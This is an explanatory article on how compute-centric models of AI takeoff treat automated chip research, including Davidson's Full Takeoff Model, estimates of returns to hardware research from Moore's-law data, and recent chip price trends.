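# Automated chip research in compute-centric models of AI takeoff

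## What is automated chip research, and why do takeoff models include it?

Automated chip research is the use of AI systems to research and design better computer chips. AI developers train and run their systems on chips, so better chips let them buy more computation for the same money. More computation produces more capable AI, which can do more chip research. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, but people have supplied most of the ideas and judgement. Since 2023, several groups of economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of how the pace of AI progress changes as AI takes over the human part of this work.

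### Takeoff and effective compute

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from having a large economic impact to being able to do practically all mental work. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines it in measurable terms. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the automation would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year if it tried. Davidson acknowledges that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a 5% threshold might capture only a one-off success such as driverless cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

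To turn this into a forecast, Davidson assumes that some quantity of computation, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AI with the algorithms of 2020 to do every cognitive task, and that better algorithms only reduce the quantity needed. This assumption gives compute-centric models their name. It means that software progress has the same effect as extra hardware, so both can be measured in a single unit, effective compute. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one computing operation counts as ten.

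The effective compute in the largest training run (the long computation in which a developer produces a new AI model) is a product of three things:

**effective compute = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/$ is the number of them a dollar buys. Suppose software doubles in efficiency, FLOP/$ rises by half and the developer triples its spending. Effective compute then rises by 2 × 1.5 × 3, or ninefold. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add, and doubling FLOP/$ raises effective compute as much as doubling software efficiency or spending. Davidson's central guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. On that guess, takeoff lasts as long as effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold.

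This assumption is strong because it rules out the possibility that human-level AI needs a new kind of algorithm that no amount of 2020-style training could match. Davidson's framework also has no term for training data, and it assumes that capability rises smoothly with research effort. Some later papers relax parts of this. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats data as a separate possible constraint on AI progress. All these models still assume that cheaper computation makes AI more capable, which is why chip research is relevant.

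An earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, assumed that FLOP/$ doubles every two and a half years whatever AI does. Davidson replaced this fixed trend with a research sector in which spending on hardware research drives FLOP/$ and AI does a growing share of the research, so hardware progress can speed up during takeoff. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the three production functions at the core of the simulation that accompanies his report. These equations calculate output from inputs for goods and services, software research and hardware research. Epoch AI, the research group that coded the simulation, also had hardware and software research drive growth in its own later model, *GATE* (2025).

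### Better chips and more chips

Several kinds of firm do hardware research. Designers such as NVIDIA work out a chip's architecture, meaning how it divides its area between arithmetic units, memory and the connections among them, and then turn it into circuits. They also verify that the design works as intended before a factory makes it, because fixing a fault afterwards can take months. Firms such as Synopsys and Cadence sell the software for this work. Manufacturers such as TSMC develop the processes, long sequences of physical and chemical steps, that put billions of transistors on a piece of silicon. Toolmakers supply the factories. The best known, ASML, builds the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to project circuit patterns onto the silicon.

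Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, divides this list into better designs for existing manufacturing processes and new tools and processes for making faster chips. The two kinds of work reach the market at different speeds, and they differ in how much a computer can do by itself, because a circuit can be designed in software but a new process has to be tested on real silicon. The models therefore assume that AI can take over only the cognitive work. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines chip technology as the cognitive research and design work at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and similar firms. Davidson's model reserves a fixed share of hardware research tasks for equipment, and neither people nor AI can do those tasks, so "fully automated" chip research in this literature still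 involves laboratories and test wafers.

Hardware research does not include building more factories. It raises FLOP/$, for example by finding a way to get twice the computation from a chip of the same price. Building a second copy of an existing factory doubles the number of chips without necessarily changing FLOP/$. In Davidson's identity, the second factory affects the spending term, because developers can only spend more on chips if more chips are made. Davidson's guess that world spending on computation will double about every three years is based partly on how long a factory takes to build.

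The boundary between chip research and chip production is not always clear. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that FLOP/$ reflects not only chips' speed but also their energy efficiency and the cost of making and running them. A lithography machine that handles more wafers an hour makes each chip cheaper and also increases the number of chips, so designing one contributes to both sides. The models count designing such a machine as research, and building and installing it as production.

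### Three loops and three explosions

Forethought's March 2025 paper sorts the ways AI could improve AI into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and methods of use, which make AI better. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips without adding factories, and the better chips make AI better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. The larger stock of chips makes AI better, and the better AI designs better robots.

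Forethought expects the loops to start in that order, with each continuing as the next begins. This leads to three kinds of "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself.

| Intelligence explosion | Loops it needs | Work that AI takes over | Who would hold power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Research at AI developers | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the US |
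| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Also research at chip designers, manufacturers and toolmakers | Also, indirectly, the chip supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | All three | Also the physical labour of making chips | Also countries with a large industrial base, such as China |

This scheme has no separate category for an explosion driven by chip technology alone, because Forethought expects software research to be automated by the time chip research is. The scheme leaves open whether a chip loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Forethought also calls the choice of three loops "somewhat arbitrary", since one could separate chip design from lithography research, or basic materials science from both.

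Much of the recent debate concerns only the software loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that an explosion could come from hardware, software or both, but they concentrate on software. They argue that AI systems are improving quickly at AI research and that a developer can use a better system for further research almost at once, while hardware gains wait on manufacturing and construction. This is a good reason to watch software first, but models should still include chips because software research needs computation for its experiments. If a fixed stock of chips limits those experiments too much, the software loop may fade after a burst of progress. In that case, as Forethought stresses, better chips could still lead to an explosion that software could not have produced, so the chip loop matters most to people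 who doubt the software loop.

### From Good's argument to equations

The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument contains no quantities and does not separate the machine's hardware from its software.

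One of the first people to supply quantities was Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, and the loop in question was a hardware loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, treated computer scientists as the workforce that makes computing cheaper and then let AI join them. Write *c* for the size of this workforce, people and machines together, starting at 1. Write *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* for yearly spending on machine researchers. Then:

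**rate of increase of *c* = *R* × *x***

**proportional growth rate of *x* = *A* × *c***

The budget buys machine researchers at the current price of computation, and that price falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that the human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years. Once the machines match the humans, the doubling time is two years, and it keeps shrinking. Under these equations, *c* reaches infinity at a definite date for any positive budget. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, that date is a little over four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget, it is about 11 years away.

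Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and took it as a sign that the equations stop holding before that date. The doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily, since the fall had so far depended on radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed this model and others, including several by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Since models produce explosions easily, a predicted explosion is credible only if the equations describe real research.

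Solomonoff's equations fail that test in one respect, because in them the twentieth doubling of computing power takes no more research than the first. In the chip industry, later doublings have taken far more. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's sceptical paper on the singularity cites an estimate that the productivity of the research behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Cunningham and colleagues similarly object that Good's intelligence explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find. The newer models, from Davidson's to the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), start from a theory of economic growth in which ideas do get harder to find.

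### The four quantities: λ, β, r and f

That theory comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Applied to chips, with *Q* for chip quality in FLOP/$ and *L* for the amount of research going on at a given time, its central equation is:

**growth rate of *Q* = constant × *L*^λ ÷ *Q*^β**

The parallelisation penalty, λ, measures how much researchers get in each other's way, since teams may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. Ord uses the economists' phrase for this, "stepping on toes". With λ = 1, there is no penalty, and doubling the research doubles the pace. With λ = 0.5, doubling the research raises the pace by only about 41%.

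The parameter β measures diminishing returns, or how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. Economists call this effect "fishing out" because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If β is 0.5, then once chips are four times as good, the same researchers improve them by half the original percentage each year. Solomonoff's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is zero.

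Returns to research, r, combine the two, as λ divided by β. In words, r is the number of times chip quality doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Cumulative research means all the effort so far added up, so that 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100 people. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, and a doubling of all past research makes chips four times as good. Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate the ratio from data: when both grow steadily, it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. (Ord gives the letter r to a different expression, 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β does, but the two numbers are not otherwise comparable.)

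The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks in a sector that AI performs, and f_H is that fraction for hardware research. When f_H is 0, research effort grows only as fast as firms can hire people and buy equipment. When f_H is 1, AI does all the thinking, and research effort grows with the number and ability of the AI systems that the available chips can run. A forecast of f may count the tasks that AI could readily take over given enough chips to run it, as Davidson's milestones do, or the tasks that firms actually hand over. The second number may be lower because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, slow adoption or regulation can keep people in jobs that AI could do.

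A rising f_H lets each improvement in chips add to the research effort behind the next one, while β raises the effort the next one requires. The chip loop speeds up if the available effort grows faster than the required effort, and dies away if it grows more slowly. In a 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues put the break-even point for a fully automated loop at r = 1.

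## How much better do chips get when research effort doubles?

Over the past half-century, each doubling of cumulative research on computer chips has come with roughly five doublings of FLOP/$. Davidson's 2023 report and the 2026 paper on explosive growth both estimate this ratio, called r, at close to 5, far above the break-even value of 1. Both estimates rely on the same research spending data, which a group of economists collected to answer a different question, so the figure is less certain than their agreement suggests.

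### The research equation

The models describe how much chip quality, *Q*, improves in a year when research effort is *L*:

**improvement in *Q* per year = constant × *L*^λ × *Q*^(1 − β)**

Dividing both sides by *Q* gives the growth-rate version of Jones's equation. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but can continue at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing.

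The exponent 1 − β determines how the absolute yearly gain in FLOP/$ from the same team changes over time. The gain grows if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and shrinks if β is above 1.

Moving the terms in *Q* to one side and summing over the years gives r. If the earliest chips were poor enough to ignore, *Q*^β is proportional to the sum of *L*^λ. When λ = 1, that sum is cumulative research, so *Q* is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore produces 1/β doublings of *Q*, so r = 1/β. At β = 0.2, that is five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement.

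With a parallelisation penalty, doubling the research effort in a year less than doubles what that year adds to the total. If effort *L* grows at a steady rate *g*, then *L*^λ grows at λ*g*, and its accumulated total settles to the same rate. For *Q*^β to grow at that rate, *Q* has to grow at λ*g*/β. Cumulative research effort grows at *g*, so r, the number of times *Q* doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is λ/β.

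An economist can therefore calculate r from the two growth rates without knowing λ. If λ is 3/4 instead of 1, the same history implies a β of 0.15 instead of 0.2, but r is 5 in both cases.

### The effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, wanted to know whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate, as many theories of economic growth assume. Moore's law was a natural test, because the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1971. With continuous compounding, which economists generally use for such calculations, that is 35% a year. (The ordinary year-on-year increase is 41%.)

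Their 2017 working paper explains how they measured research effort. They started with the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided each year's spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, although some of the money paid for equipment and materials.

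On this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while chips kept improving at a roughly constant rate. That is why research productivity fell 18-fold. The fall makes diminishing returns look steeper than they were, because chips improved by far more than 18-fold. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density.

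Bloom and colleagues express the same result as β = 7/35 = 0.2, with λ set to 1. This is one of the lowest values among the technologies they studied. Their two estimates for corn yields are 4.5 and 7.2, and their figure for the US economy as a whole is 3.4, equivalent to an r of about 0.3. They attribute the sharp fall in semiconductor research productivity to how quickly firms expanded the research. Demand for better chips grew so fast that the extra research was worth paying for even as each researcher achieved less.

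The estimate depends on which research is counted. In the table below, the implied r is 35% divided by the growth of research effort. The "narrow" measures multiply each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. The "broad" measure counts all R&D at specialist chip firms.

| Research counted, 1971–2014 | Rise in effort | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
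| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel row is weak evidence about the industry, since Intel did only 0.4% of the research in 1971 and its budget grew partly because it displaced other firms. The differences among the other rows are harder to dismiss. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the narrow measure leaves out nearly all of Intel's later research. Some of the omitted research may have been on chip architecture, which also raises FLOP/$. Counting it would increase the measured growth in research effort and therefore lower r.

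Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because less talented recruits earn lower salaries, so they already count for less when effort is measured by spending. They also suggest that duplication may be a small problem when research expands gradually, but accept that it could be a larger one if someone tried to double research within a year. In takeoff models, AI could multiply research effort that quickly. If effort rises tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast with λ = 1, but only 5.6 times as fast with λ = 3/4, the value they try in a robustness check. The historical r of 5 is compatible with either value of λ.

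### Davidson's estimate

The number of transistors on a chip is only a stand-in for FLOP/$, which also depends on how fast the transistors switch, how designers arrange them and what the chip costs. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses FLOP/$ itself as the output. Its input is the narrow version of Bloom and colleagues' spending series, which includes equipment makers. Davidson extended that series beyond 2015 using recent growth in R&D and adjusted it for inflation. The long-run FLOP/$ figures come from Cotra's biological anchors report, and Epoch AI supplied a separate series for GPUs, the graphics processors that developers adapted for AI.

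| Period | Growth of FLOP/$ per year | Growth of cumulative research per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs) | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

These are also continuously compounded rates. In the GPU row, 16 years of growth at 5.4% multiplies cumulative research by 2.4, or 1.25 doublings. Growth at 28% over the same years multiplies FLOP/$ by 88, or about 6.5 doublings. Dividing 6.5 by 1.25 gives 5.2 doublings of FLOP/$ per doubling of cumulative research. Dividing the growth rates, 28 by 5.4, gives the same answer.

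The value of r fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the decade after, so the equation, which treats r as constant, doesn't fit the history perfectly. If r had stayed at 7.1, slower research growth would have reduced FLOP/$ growth from 61% to 38% a year. It dropped to 23%, so slower research growth accounts for about three-fifths of the slowdown and the fall in r for the rest.

Davidson used the GPU figure, 5.2, as his median estimate of r today, compared with 1.25 for software. He made r decline as chips approach physical limits. He thought r could be higher if returns went back to their long-run average, or lower if they had worsened since 2018. He described the numbers in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

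In their 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues set β for hardware at about 0.2, which gives an r of 5. This is close to the 2023 estimate of 5.2, but the match is only weak evidence that either is right, because both use Bloom and colleagues' data on research spending. If those data miss a large amount of relevant research, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The match is also partly coincidence. The 2023 estimate uses the narrow spending series and GPU prices since 2006, whereas a β of 0.2 comes from the baseline series and transistor counts since 1971. Over roughly the same long period, Davidson's own method gives 6.7.

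### Yearly research and cumulative research

An r of 5.2 means that chips become 37 times as good when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Even if firms double their research budgets, that total will take a long time to double.

Suppose yearly research effort has been growing at 5% for a long time, so that cumulative research equals 20 years of effort at the current pace. If firms double their yearly effort overnight and let it grow at 5% from there, cumulative research starts growing at 10% a year. With λ = 1, FLOP/$ growth jumps from 26% to 52%, then gradually falls back toward 26% as the cumulative total grows. After ten years, a dollar buys about 5.6 times as much computation as it would have without the change. After 40 years, it buys about 25 times as much, still below the long-run limit of 37 times.

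This lag affects Davidson's forecast for the period after governments and firms "wake up" to the economic potential of AI. He guesses that yearly spending on hardware research, excluding work done by AI systems, would then grow at about 17%. US defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and NVIDIA's R&D grew at 19% from 2016 to 2021. If cumulative research also grew at 17%, FLOP/$ would grow at 88% a year and double about every nine months. Davidson expects that reaching that pace would take more than ten years. He also worries that his model is too cautious here, because it includes faster growth in spending but no sudden jump.

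The same reasoning predicts that FLOP/$ growth will slow until spending accelerates. Yearly research effort grew at about 10% a year in the early decades but only 4–5% by the time of Davidson's report, and the growth rate of cumulative research was still falling towards that lower rate. He therefore expected FLOP/$ growth to keep slowing in the 2020s, unless the relevant research was the work on specialised AI chips, which was growing faster.

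### What counts as research

Most of the possible corrections to these estimates lower r, but measuring research input in researchers instead of dollars raises it. Davidson adjusts spending for inflation, while Bloom and colleagues divide it by skilled wages. When skilled wages rise faster than prices, the number of researchers a budget can fund grows more slowly than the budget does in real terms. If wages had outpaced prices by one percentage point a year, the 5.4% growth in the GPU row would become 4.4%, and r would rise from 5.2 to 6.4. Researchers are arguably the better unit here because the model has AI replacing researchers.

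Neither method accounts well for the computers that chip engineers use. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) describes the chip industry as a self-reinforcing process, in which cheaper computing made it cheaper to model and engineer the next chips. A dollar spent on simulation in 2010 bought vastly more computation than a dollar in 1980, however one adjusts for inflation or wages. Research input that includes this computation therefore grew faster than the spending series, and the true r is lower. There is also a risk of double counting, because the historical r already includes some of the benefit of better chips helping to design better chips, and a takeoff model then adds a similar feedback loop. None of these sources estimates how large the overlap is.

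The choice of which research to include has a larger effect. According to Davidson, NVIDIA's R&D spending grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. GPUs' FLOP/$ grew 28% a year over almost the same period, so r would be only 2 if NVIDIA's spending were the right input. That is surely too low, because NVIDIA's chips also benefited from research at TSMC and toolmakers, and TSMC's R&D grew only 4–5% a year. Still, research on AI chips has probably grown faster than semiconductor research as a whole, so counting only AI chip research gives a lower r. An r of 2 would still be twice the break-even value.

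A wider definition would add materials science or the rest of computing and electronics. If those fields grew more slowly than semiconductor research, including them would raise r. But doubling research across the wider field would also take more money, so the higher r would not make progress cheaper. Davidson puts semiconductor R&D at roughly $70–80 billion a year and computing and electronics R&D at roughly $400 billion. He thinks the narrow definition fits the next few years better, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. He favours the wide definition over longer periods, when progress may depend on new kinds of computing.

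Missing data from the early years would instead make the estimate of r too low. Bloom and colleagues took care to include firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some early research. If they did, research effort started from a higher level and grew more slowly than they calculated, and r is higher than 5.

### What counts as progress

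Bloom and colleagues measure output as transistors per chip, which leaves out cost. Flamm's account of manufacturing shows how far growth in transistors per dollar can differ from growth in transistors per chip. Each new generation of process technology, or "node", shrank the smallest features on a chip by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor. The cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly constant over the long run. With a new node every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, the cost of a transistor therefore fell by about 21% a year. When nodes began to arrive every two years, it fell by nearly 30% a year. Transistors per dollar thus grew at a continuous rate of about 23% and then 35% a year. Dividing these rates by the baseline 6.8% growth in research effort gives an r of 3.4 for the three-year cycle and 5.1 for the two-year cycle.

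FLOP/$ grew much faster than this before 2008, at 61% a year, partly because smaller transistors also switched faster and designers found better ways to use them. Flamm reports that processor performance improved much more slowly after 2000. The r of 7.1 for 1970–2008 therefore includes a source of progress that later weakened, which is a good reason to prefer Davidson's more recent figures.

Some savings in manufacturing may not be repeated either. The industry kept the cost per area down by moving to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which factories make chips. It last did so around 2002, when it moved to wafers 300 millimetres in diameter. Manufacturers expected to adopt 450-millimetre wafers about a decade later but never did. By 2018, Intel was taking nearly four years between new nodes.

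Lower-precision arithmetic also improves chips, but only up to a limit. AI systems tolerate rounding, so chip designers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations, and a price series that counts all operations equally records this as a doubling of FLOP/$. In a period with as little research growth as Davidson's GPU row, one such doubling adds 0.8 to r. Going from 32 bits to 4 provides three doublings and leaves little room for more, so a forecast should use a lower r than this kind of series implies. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman 2024) tracks performance at different precisions. That doubling time equals continuous growth of 30% a year, close to the 28% in the GPU row, but it doesn't account for the price of the hardware.

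Prices also include the seller's profit. Most spending on AI hardware goes to NVIDIA's GPUs, and Epoch AI points out that their relatively high margins reduce the performance a dollar buys. A constant margin doesn't affect the growth of FLOP/$, but a rising one makes FLOP/$ understate technical progress, and therefore r. Suppose the margin on a GPU had risen from 20% to 60% of its price over the 16 years of Davidson's GPU row. The production cost would have halved relative to the price, and r measured by cost would be 6.0 instead of 5.2. When margins fall, the bias reverses because FLOP/$ rises without any research, though only until competition has eliminated the margins.

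### Where the gains came from

Davidson assumes for simplicity that all growth in FLOP/$ comes from hardware research. Factories also improve with experience, as engineers find the causes of faulty chips and learn to use the machines more efficiently. Flamm notes that the share of working chips on a wafer rose over time, which lowered the cost of each working chip. Production and research budgets grew together for decades, so we can't separate the two effects from their growth rates alone. If production experience accounted for a fifth of FLOP/$ growth, r would fall from 5.2 to about 4.2. AI that speeds up research without increasing production would not speed up that fifth of the growth.

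Better organisation also contributed. In the early 1990s, SEMATECH, a US research consortium, sponsored a shared timetable for introducing new manufacturing technology. Lenses, materials, machines and design software all had to be ready at the same time, and suppliers could see from the timetable when that was. According to Flamm, this coordination appears to have raised the pace of innovation for more than a decade. The faster pace makes the return on research look better in the data, so the estimates of r are somewhat too high for a future without a similar improvement.

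Chip makers also borrowed ideas from other fields, including optics, factory automation and materials science. Bloom and colleagues do not regard this as a problem for their study, because outside ideas would raise the measured productivity of semiconductor research, and they found that it fell. Subtracting the outside help would only strengthen their conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find.

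This outside help also makes r too high for use in takeoff models. The historical estimate attributes all of the progress in chips to semiconductor research, although some of it came from other fields, so a model that uses this estimate will predict too much progress from additional chip research. The size of the error depends on what AI automates. If AI speeds up chip firms' research but not the rest of science, the supply of outside ideas will not keep up, and the effective r will be lower than 5. If AI speeds up all of science, chip makers will have more outside ideas to use, and the historical value will be more accurate.

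### Chip prices since 2023

The 2026 paper assumes that FLOP/$ grows by 37% a year, but more recent data show faster growth. Epoch AI (2026, updated 5 November) finds that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, so the paper's figure is just inside it. FLOP/$ doubles every 26 months at 37% annual growth and every 21 months at 49%.

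Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, a unit that gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so the move to lower precision should account for little of this growth. A comparison of two NVIDIA products suggests that the pace has been similar since 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did that year and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over the roughly nine years between the two chips, that is also close to 49% a year.

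Davidson's prediction of a continued slowdown has therefore not come true for AI chips, perhaps because his exception for specialised chips applied. But the faster trend does not show that r is higher than 5, because cumulative research may also have grown faster. Growth of 49% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 40%. If cumulative research were still growing at 5.4%, r would be 7.4. If r is 5, cumulative research must have been growing at 8%, which is plausible given that NVIDIA's R&D was already growing at 19% before the recent boom. If cumulative research were growing at 20%, r would be only 2.

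The trend also reflects changes in what customers buy. Epoch AI's figure is an average over all purchases, and gains have come in spurts as spending shifted to each new generation of chips. Google's TPU v6e offers more performance per dollar than the average purchase, so if buyers moved from NVIDIA's GPUs to cheaper chips of this kind, the average would improve even if no chip did. Three years of such data are not enough to determine r without a matching measure of research effort, and Bloom and colleagues' series stops in 2014.

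## How does the Full Takeoff Model turn automated chip research into cheaper compute?

With an r of about 5, a forecaster can calculate how much chips improve when cumulative research doubles, but not how soon that doubling happens once AI does some of the research. Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 to calculate that timing. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines Cotra's estimates of the compute needed to train human-level AI with earlier economic models of automation. The resulting simulation advances one time step at a time.

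### One step of the simulation

Each step begins with a level of software, a level of FLOP/$, a stock of chips and a budget. The simulation then makes five calculations that matter for chips:

1. It multiplies software, FLOP/$ and spending to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It works out which tasks AI trained with that much effective compute can do, and checks that the available chips could run enough AI to replace everyone who does those tasks.
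3. It combines the work of AI, people and equipment into a single quantity, hardware research input.
4. It adds this input to the total from all earlier years and raises FLOP/$ accordingly.
5. It adds newly made chips to the world's stock, so the next step begins with more compute.

Better chips speed up later research by allowing larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more of the research tasks, and by running more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. The simulation models software research in much the same way. It also calculates world output, which affects how much money is available for chips.

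For the second calculation, Davidson guessed that with 2020 algorithms it would take 10^36 operations to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and 10^32 to train AI that can do 20% of them. The simulation fills in the rest of the curve so that each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the one before. Davidson set the requirements slightly lower for research than for the rest of the economy, so AI that can do 20% of all cognitive work might already do 40% of the work in hardware and software research.

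The compute needed to run the AI rarely affects when a task is automated, because chip research employs few people compared with the number of AI workers that such large amounts of compute could run. The size of the training run nearly always determines the timing. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation starts with 16 million people in hardware research, which is 10 to 100 times too many. This error has little effect, again because the available compute could run so many AI workers.

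### Combining AI, people and equipment

The full report explains the third calculation with a simplified formula. *K* is the equipment used in hardware research, *L* is the number of people, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f_H is the automated share:

**research input = *K*^0.3 × *L*^(0.7 × (1 − f_H)) × *C*^(0.7 × f_H)**

Each exponent is an input's share of the work. Equipment's share stays at 30% regardless of what AI can do. The other 70% is thinking, which shifts from people to AI as f_H rises from 0 to 1. Before any automation, doubling the number of people raises research input by 62%. After full automation, adding people has no effect, and doubling the compute for AI researchers raises research input by 62%.

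Suppose people and equipment each grow by 17% a year and effective compute by 100%, which are Davidson's round figures for the period after investors take AI seriously. With no automation, research input grows by 17%. When AI does a quarter of the thinking, people and equipment contribute 14 percentage points and AI contributes 17.5, so research input grows by about 31%. With full automation, it grows by 75%. By this formula, AI becomes the main source of growth in chip research once it does about a quarter of the thinking.

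The true threshold is probably higher, because the simplified formula makes it too easy to substitute one input for another. The simulation itself uses an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the tasks that AI can't do limit how much the other tasks can contribute.

### What automating half the tasks does

If AI automates a share *x* of the cognitive tasks in research, Davidson's best-guess settings imply that research input rises by a factor between two limits:

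**minimum = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)**

**maximum = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)^3**

If AI automates half of the research tasks (*x* = 50%), people move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work as before. If AI provides just as much work on each of its own tasks, every task gets twice the input and total research input doubles, which is the minimum increase.

AI can do much more work on each task in its half than humans do on each task in theirs, because developers can run many copies. The extra work helps less and less, since research still needs the human half. If a chip designer can generate a million candidate layouts but has engineers to assess only a thousand, more layouts add little. With ten times as much AI work per task as human work, research input rises 4.6-fold. With a hundred times as much, it rises 6.6-fold, and even unlimited AI labour can't raise it more than eightfold.

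The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's guess about how well work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. The parameter ρ represents this, and the exponent equals 1 − 1/ρ. Davidson chose ρ = −0.5, an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. If ρ were −1, an elasticity of one half, the exponent would be 2, and automating half the tasks could raise research input at most fourfold.

| Share of thinking automated | Minimum multiplier | Maximum multiplier |
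|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

Most of the speed-up therefore comes late. Going from 50% to 75% automation raises the maximum speed-up by a factor of eight, the same as going from 0% to 50%. This is why progress in the simulation looks almost ordinary until shortly before full automation.

The multipliers apply to research input, and chip progress speeds up by less than the multiplier if researchers get in each other's way. Davidson's rough best guess for this parallelisation penalty was λ = 2/3, so eight times the input makes progress four times as fast. The multipliers also exclude equipment. They compound with growth in human research, so if firms double their human research and automation doubles the input again, research input quadruples.

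The model also treats AI as more productive than human researchers, partly because it can work faster. Davidson cited two people who thought AI could run 1,000 times as fast as a person, so that one AI could do the work of 1,000 people without having to coordinate with 999 colleagues. With λ = 2/3, avoiding that crowding multiplies research productivity by 10. Davidson added a factor of 3 for working without sleep or leisure and a factor of 2 for better motivation. All three factors are guesses, and multiplying them makes AI 60 times as productive in research. This partly answers the objection that a tool which makes every engineer faster shouldn't carry the same penalty as hiring more engineers.

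### The limit set by equipment

AI can speed up chip research only so far, because some of the tasks can be done only by equipment. Davidson guessed that if AI supplied unlimited thinking but laboratories got no new equipment, hardware research would go about 100 times as fast. He guessed that the equivalent speedup for producing goods and services would be only about 6 times.

The 100-fold limit depends heavily on how far better thinking can make up for a lack of equipment. In equations of this kind, the limit equals the equipment share raised to the power 1/ρ. With an equipment share of 30%, the earlier ρ of −0.5 would give a limit of only 11-fold, and a 100-fold limit requires a ρ of about −0.26. Davidson's guess therefore implies that AI can make up for missing equipment more easily than for missing human work.

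This has some merit, because a very large and capable research team could get more out of each test wafer by choosing experiments better and simulating more of them beforehand. How much more is unknown, and no experiment supports the figure.

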